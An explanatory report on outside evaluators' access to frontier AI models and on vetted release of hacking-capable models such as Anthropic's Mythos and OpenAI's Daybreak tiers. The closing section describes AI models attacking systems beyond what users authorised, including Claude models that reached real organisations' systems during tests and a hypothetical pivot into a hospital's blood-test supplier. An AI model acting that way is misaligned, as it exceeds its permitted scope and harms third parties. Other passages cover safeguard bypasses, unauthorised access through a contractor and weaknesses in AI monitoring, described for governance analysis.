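- Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. These would typically require them to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for about 90 days and leave other people's data alone.
- Under a technical safe harbour, a company agrees not to penalize such researchers' accounts. It also offers an independent review of applications and a way to appeal against suspensions.

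An attacker can claim to be a researcher. This matters more for account suspensions than for the legal promise. A court can decide afterwards whether someone followed the rules, but reviewing an attacker's account later can't prevent the harm that an early suspension could. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organizations vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse under their credentials.

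Safe harbours are also limited in what they cover. A company's promise not to sue doesn't stop prosecutors from bringing charges. Longpre and colleagues' proposal applies to released models, so it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to evaluate a model with reduced safeguards. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their existing promises much less reassuring. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety.

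### When monitoring exposes the evaluator

Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem between developers and evaluators, in which each side needs information that the other has reason to hide. Evaluators want to know about the model's design and training. Developers want to know that evaluators are keeping to the agreed limits, but if they check by monitoring the evaluation, they may see the test questions and learn how the evaluators work.

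A developer that records the test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would then mean little. Because of this risk, testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark and held back a fully private set. Even a developer that knows only the scoring method could improve the score without fixing the underlying problem.

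Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that recognized the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place.

There is also a case for letting developers watch evaluators test their models. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could help by telling evaluators more about the model, without seeing the tests. Evaluators might then spend some time rediscovering things the company already knew, but their results would be more independent.

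A neutral intermediary could solve part of the problem. In the mock-company test, it could keep the logs and tell the developer whether the model had attacked anything outside the permitted list, without revealing the tasks. It would also need the authority to stop the run, since the developer couldn't monitor the test. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and developers would have to give up some control.

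Technical solutions are less mature. In one demonstration, researchers used a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, to keep the company's and the evaluator's information private from each other. The setup could run only benchmark tests, and the evaluator could still see the model's architecture. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a company wasn't recording what evaluators sent to its model.

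### When is it worth admitting another group?

In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to let one more group study a dangerous model. The group's work has a 5% chance of averting 100 units of harm, and the group has a 1% chance of leaking something that causes 1,000 units of harm. Admitting the group would avert an expected 5 units of harm and cause an expected 10, so the company should refuse. If monitoring lowers the chance of a leak to 0.3%, the expected harm from a leak falls to 3 units and admitting the group becomes worthwhile.

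The benefit equals the cost when the chance of a leak is:

(0.05 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.5%

Monitoring can reduce the benefit of access as well as the risk. If evaluators hold back their best tests because the developer might copy them, their chance of preventing the harm could fall from 5% to 3%, which would cancel the gain from monitoring. A later group of evaluators also adds less than an earlier one if it would mostly find the same problems.

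| Case (invented figures) | Expected benefit | Expected cost of a leak | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Monitoring, but evaluators hold back their best tests | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Monitoring, but the group is half as likely to find anything new | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

Nobody can yet estimate most of these inputs for a real model. The 5% depends on whether the group would find something employees had missed and whether the company would act on it. The size of the averted harm has to be guessed because the harm never happened. Too few outsiders have had deep access for anyone to estimate a leak rate, so nobody can measure how much monitoring reduces it.

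Casper and colleagues argue that contracts and other safeguards could make auditors about as unlikely to leak as a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. If that is right, adding six evaluators to 500 employees with similar access would raise the risk of a leak by only about 1%. But evaluators may also work for the developer's rivals, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they could unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

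### On-site, remote and staged access

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can study a model in depth while its weights stay in the building. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. METR and Redwood Research tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who had an escort and used an OpenAI computer that never left the premises.

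The two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which suggests that even a small team with deep access can be useful. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, so readers couldn't judge whether the summary was complete.

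Secure remote environments are cheaper than on-site access and open to people who can't travel. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators can use temporary accounts with limited rights. Remote evaluators can photograph a screen more easily than evaluators on site, so documents probably need stricter limits.

Staged access starts with limited permissions and adds more as the work progresses. This reduces the damage an unreliable group could do before anyone noticed. It suits a study lasting several months much better than a test in the week before a release, when evaluators might run out of time before reaching the stage they need.

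### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Embedded evaluators can study how a company makes decisions as well as what its models do. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, one could have asked who had allowed the test to restart.

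On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work there. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and, in general, details of model architecture, since evaluators may also work for other companies. METR has agreed to keep the work separate even from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

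METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much. These terms are clearly better than those of the OpenAI pilot, but other scientists still can't repeat METR's work.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organization SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Because a company could suppress an unfavourable review from the lowest tier, readers should know which tier a published result came from.

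Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it would still have a reason to protect the partnership.

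On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months, and its assessment has two stages. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, whereas most outside evaluators have had to rely on black-box tests.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Evaluators receive only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs, rather than the access an employee has. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it gives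 OpenAI considerable control over findings that depend on what employees say.

These teams are also limited by their small size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. They probably can't review everything, but they can still learn a lot from a sample if they choose it themselves, because the company can't predict which records they will read.

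| Remedy | What it protects | What it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Weights and documents | Deep study by a few people | Expensive, and the developer can watch the evaluators |
| Secure remote environment | Weights | Deep tests by more groups | Harder to prevent leaks from the screen |
| Staged access | The developer, while trust is still low | Deeper study over time | Too slow for a short evaluation |
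| Safe harbour | Researchers, from lawsuits and suspensions | Uninvited tests of released models | Doesn't cover unreleased models |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreed categories of secrets | Study of the company's decisions as well as its models | Few people, whom the company chooses |

These remedies work best together. Embedded evaluators can investigate a model before outsiders can use it, and after its release, safe harbours allow a much larger and less friendly group to look for what the evaluators missed.

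### Legal duties to give access

According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it, and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate for most evaluations. For outside monitoring after release, signatories must also provide the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning.

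The Code doesn't say when evaluators should get grey-box or white-box access. Charnock and colleagues think it requires at least AL1, but acknowledge that other interpretations are reasonable. A company could therefore meet the 20-day standard and still give evaluators too little access to answer their questions.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Bucknall and colleagues note that it allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so the company doesn't choose its evaluators. They also warn that a badly written access requirement could seriously compromise a model's security. A regulator that can demand access should therefore have to protect what it receives at least as well as the developer does.

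The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to independent external auditors, but it is voluntary. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public.

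## Should the most capable models be open only to vetted users?

Outside evaluators help a developer find out how dangerous a model is, but the developer still has to decide who may use it. The developer can sell the model to everyone with strong safeguards, or use vetted access, which means offering it with weaker safeguards to people and organizations whose identity and purpose have been checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both used vetted access in 2026 for models that are unusually good at hacking, because the people who defend computer systems need that ability too.

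### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't offer the model to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave it to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic aimed to give defenders a head start before attackers could use similar models.

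By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then admitting about 150 more organizations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Glasswing's members, about 200 by SC Media's count, received Mythos 5, a more powerful successor to Mythos Preview.

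The public and restricted products can be the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 (public) and Mythos 5.2 (restricted) are the same model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. An ordinary customer therefore loses very little on most work.

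### How a small firm would apply

In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals into three tiers, which now cover Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
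| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, writing attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Suppose a firm of three penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses, wants to use Mythos on a hospital's network and applies for Red Team Access. If the firm has no industry accreditation, it must show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services and employs at least two certified testers. It also needs evidence of recent work, such as a redacted report.

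The firm must then attest to its own security, including phishing-resistant logins, limits on outgoing connections and background checks on staff. Anthropic prefers documents it can verify independently, but it relies on the firm's word for much of this. If 100 organizations filled all their Red Team places, 7,500 people would have access. That is close to the 8,902 people who had active assessments under the US pathogen rules in 2024, but the FBI checks the records of people who apply to work with pathogens.

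Approval lets the firm use the model only on its own systems. It needs a second approval to work for the hospital, which will receive finished reports and never prompt the model. The firm's administrator must also put the testers in a separate workspace. If an organization exceeds its user limit, a fail-safe default removes the special access from all its workspaces until it complies.

Some safeguards still apply to vetted users. In an approval email published by the software company Fintable (2026), Anthropic said that the programme lifts blocks only on dual-use work, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. Developing ransomware, for example, remains prohibited.

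By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, and people review what its automated monitors flag. Thirty days may be too short if the monitors miss a problem and someone notices it months later. Exemptions already let some customers use the programme without any retention. Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. The records would stay on the customer's infrastructure.

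Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, in August 2026. The Stack reported that the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, was for defensive work, while members of Daybreak Red could also use models trained specifically for hacking. A new model for the Red tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, can find previously unknown flaws and combine several into one attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

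Under OpenAI's current terms, ordinary customers and most members of Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6 Astra only with its standard safeguards. Astra refuses fewer hacking requests if the customer's organization has approval for Daybreak Red. For the same treatment from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Red must be switched on for the request itself. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model, requires a further approval.

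These permissions are off by default. An administrator must enable them for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also turn them on. A tester who has finished attacking a client's network can therefore turn the safeguards back on before fixing a spreadsheet. This applies least privilege to individual requests as well as to people.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
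|---|---|---|
| Who can get offensive capabilities? | Approved organizations | Approved organizations, with a few exceptions for individuals |
| What records does the company keep? | Data for 30 days by default, with human review of flags | No automatic exemption from data retention; no period given in the Daybreak terms |
| Who decides? | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
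| What can a rejected applicant do? | Reapply after seven days | No appeal described |
| What if the model wrongly blocks approved work? | Check the account and tier, then escalate | Contact support |

Neither company describes a way for rejected applicants to appeal to anyone independent. An appeal matters more here than it would for an ordinary product, because a penetration tester without these models may lose business to competitors who have them. The company may also have little reason to reconsider a rejection, since it would take the blame for an attack by a customer it had approved but probably not for one that a rejected defender failed to stop.

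### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing's access controls reportedly failed on its first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

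Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes a longer extract. Bloomberg's source had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group used this access and guessed where to find Mythos, partly from details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers. The source said the group had not asked Mythos to do any hacking and, to avoid attention, had stuck to tasks like building simple websites. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

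Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported, telling CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had found no sign that the problem extended beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. The claims about the group's size, its methods and its harmless use of the model therefore rest on Bloomberg's report. A member of the group would have an obvious reason to describe its behaviour as harmless.

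If the report is right, the group bypassed Anthropic's vetting of the Glasswing partners by coming in through a supplier that already had access for a different purpose. A developer's access list therefore has to include every contractor who tests, trains or maintains its models, and everyone those contractors give an account to. Irregular's mistakes with test networks showed that suppliers are part of the reach boundary, and this case shows that they are part of the access boundary too.

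With least-privilege access, the Mercor breach would have mattered much less. A contractor hired to evaluate one model needs credentials only for that model, and those credentials should fail on any other, even if the contractor knows where it is. Monitoring could also have caught the group sooner, but monitoring for hacking wouldn't flag a stranger building websites. It would have to check whether the account had any reason to use Mythos.

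Neither account suggests that the group copied the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore end the misuse by revoking access once it had found every user account involved, which wouldn't have worked if the group had stolen the weights.

### The directive on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

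Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. This account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in getting the order lifted.

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, and said it had to do so to ensure compliance. It presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, since neither a payment card nor an internet address reveals citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Anthropic's current identity checks wouldn't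 fully solve this problem, because it accepts driving licences from individual applicants and foreigners can hold them.

The directive was also poorly suited to its apparent purpose. American criminals can get past a model's safeguards with the same methods as foreign ones, yet the directive cut off foreign hospitals and banks that were using the models for defence. The government may have used this legal power because it was the quickest to apply.

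Two days later, more than 100 security specialists asked the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, which included people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Their letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, argued that the research behind the directive had tested whether the model could recognize insecure code, which any model that writes secure code needs to do. It also said that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the results. The signatories didn't all want AI regulation, but they asked that any rules rest on scientific evaluations and give companies time to fix problems.

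Anthropic later announced that the controls on Mythos 5 had been lifted and that it had restored access for a set of US organizations, with the government's approval. Its Fable models are also on sale again. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what persuaded the government, so it is hard to say whether the specialists' letter made a difference.

### What is a head start worth?

The best argument for vetted release is that it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders work. In a hypothetical case, defenders find 10,000 flaws and fix 2,000 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after two months, 6,000 flaws will still be open. If attackers need six months, defenders will have fixed them all. But if defenders can fix only 500 a month, a six-month head start still leaves 7,000 open.

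Anthropic's figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws its partners have found, and finding flaws is the easier part when a model does the searching. Someone still has to write and test each fix, and users have to install it. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program might receive 50 reports in a week and take months to deal with them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund that will give $35 million in credits to organizations working on problems like these. But credits pay for more use of the models, and a volunteer may need time more than computing power.

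Admitting more defenders should speed up repairs, but each new organization adds people who could leak or misuse access. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 within two months, so Anthropic evidently came to think the benefits of wider access justified the extra risk, at least for organizations that met its security requirements.

### Who gets left out?

All 11 of Glasswing's launch partners were based in the United States. Several, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors as well as over attackers. Starting with such companies was practical because fixing a product like Windows protects a huge number of people at once. But a small water company with old software had no direct access and had to rely on its suppliers having it.

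The selection could also look arbitrary. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum group got hold of Mythos before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency.

The current programmes are much more open, since individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lower tiers. But neither company lets them apply for the offensive tiers, even though independent researchers find many serious flaws. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which probably favours well-known organizations.

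Applicants in some countries may find approval harder to get. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organization, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. This concern is sensible when a government can demand a company's passwords, but it means that honest defenders can lose access because of laws they can't change. Anthropic also takes extra care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

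The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. A European operator that wants to test its power grid with this access therefore needs the cooperation of a foreign government, and the June directive showed how suddenly that government can change its position. Organizations outside the United States have good reason to keep a second supplier, even a weaker one.

### Does it matter if comparable models are available?

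Vetting can only prevent harm that an attacker couldn't do with some other model. If a freely available model can already do 90% of what attackers would use Mythos for, restricting Mythos prevents at most the remaining 10%. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the most important comparison because nobody can vet their users, monitor them or revoke their access.

The signatories wrote in June that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. They have long experience of using such tools, but their letter gives no measurements. Their best example, the research behind the directive, concerned insecure code that a person had already picked out. A model that can work with such code may still be unable to navigate a company's network on its own, so the example doesn't show that Kimi 2.7 could replace Mythos for an attacker.

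Anthropic's own test results suggest that capabilities spread quickly, at least within one company. In a test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 81.3% when Anthropic turned off its safeguards. So within a short time, only safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the abilities of a recently restricted model. If an open-weight model reached the same level, users could remove its safeguards.

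If open-weight models are six months behind, vetting a model's users gains little once the model is six months old. Developers could then relax the restrictions on it and apply them to its successor, roughly as OpenAI does by requiring stricter approval for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Keeping every old model restricted would inconvenience defenders for almost no benefit.

Even if other models are nearly as good as Mythos, defenders can still lose more than attackers without it, so the signatories' argument is less self-defeating than it seems. An attacker has to find only one way in, and an older model may be enough for that. A defender has to find as many flaws as possible, so a model that finds even 5% more is worth having. This is a good reason to be generous in admitting defenders, although it applies much better to tools that find and repair flaws than to tools that carry out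 whole attacks. Both companies already divide their tiers roughly this way.

### Vetting the user doesn't confine the model

Vetting customers is effective against people who would misuse a model, but much less effective against a model that goes beyond what an honest customer asked for. Suppose 1,000 people apply for access, 10 of them criminals, and vetting rejects 9 of the criminals and nobody else. Each approved user runs 100 jobs, and the model attacks something it shouldn't in 1 of every 10,000 jobs.

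| Invented example | Criminals with access | Jobs | Expected attacks the user didn't ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone admitted | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| After vetting | 1 | 99,100 | 9.9 |
| After vetting, if weaker safeguards double the rate | 1 | 99,100 | 19.8 |

Vetting excludes 90% of criminals but prevents only about 1% of the cases in which the model itself goes too far. Those cases are a real concern because vetted customers get models that refuse less, and they use them for work where straying from the target does the most damage. Releasing a model to a few hundred organizations instead of millions of users does reduce the total number of these cases, but only because the model does less work.

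*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes Claude models that reached real organizations' systems during tests. A stricter identity check would not have prevented this, because everyone who ran those tests would have passed it.

A vetted customer could have the same problem. If the three penetration testers ask Mythos to attack the hospital's network, it might find a route into the company that processes the hospital's blood tests, and follow it. The testers are honest and the hospital has agreed to the test, but the blood-testing company hasn't. Anthropic's monitors might flag the activity, although to them it would look much like the work the testers have permission to do.

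A network rule that allows connections only to the hospital's machines would stop it. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to attest that they have outbound network controls, so the programme partly covers the other boundary. But a firm can have such controls and still misconfigure them for a particular job, as two specialist companies did in Anthropic's own tests. The hospital could reasonably ask to see the firm test the connection before the model starts work.
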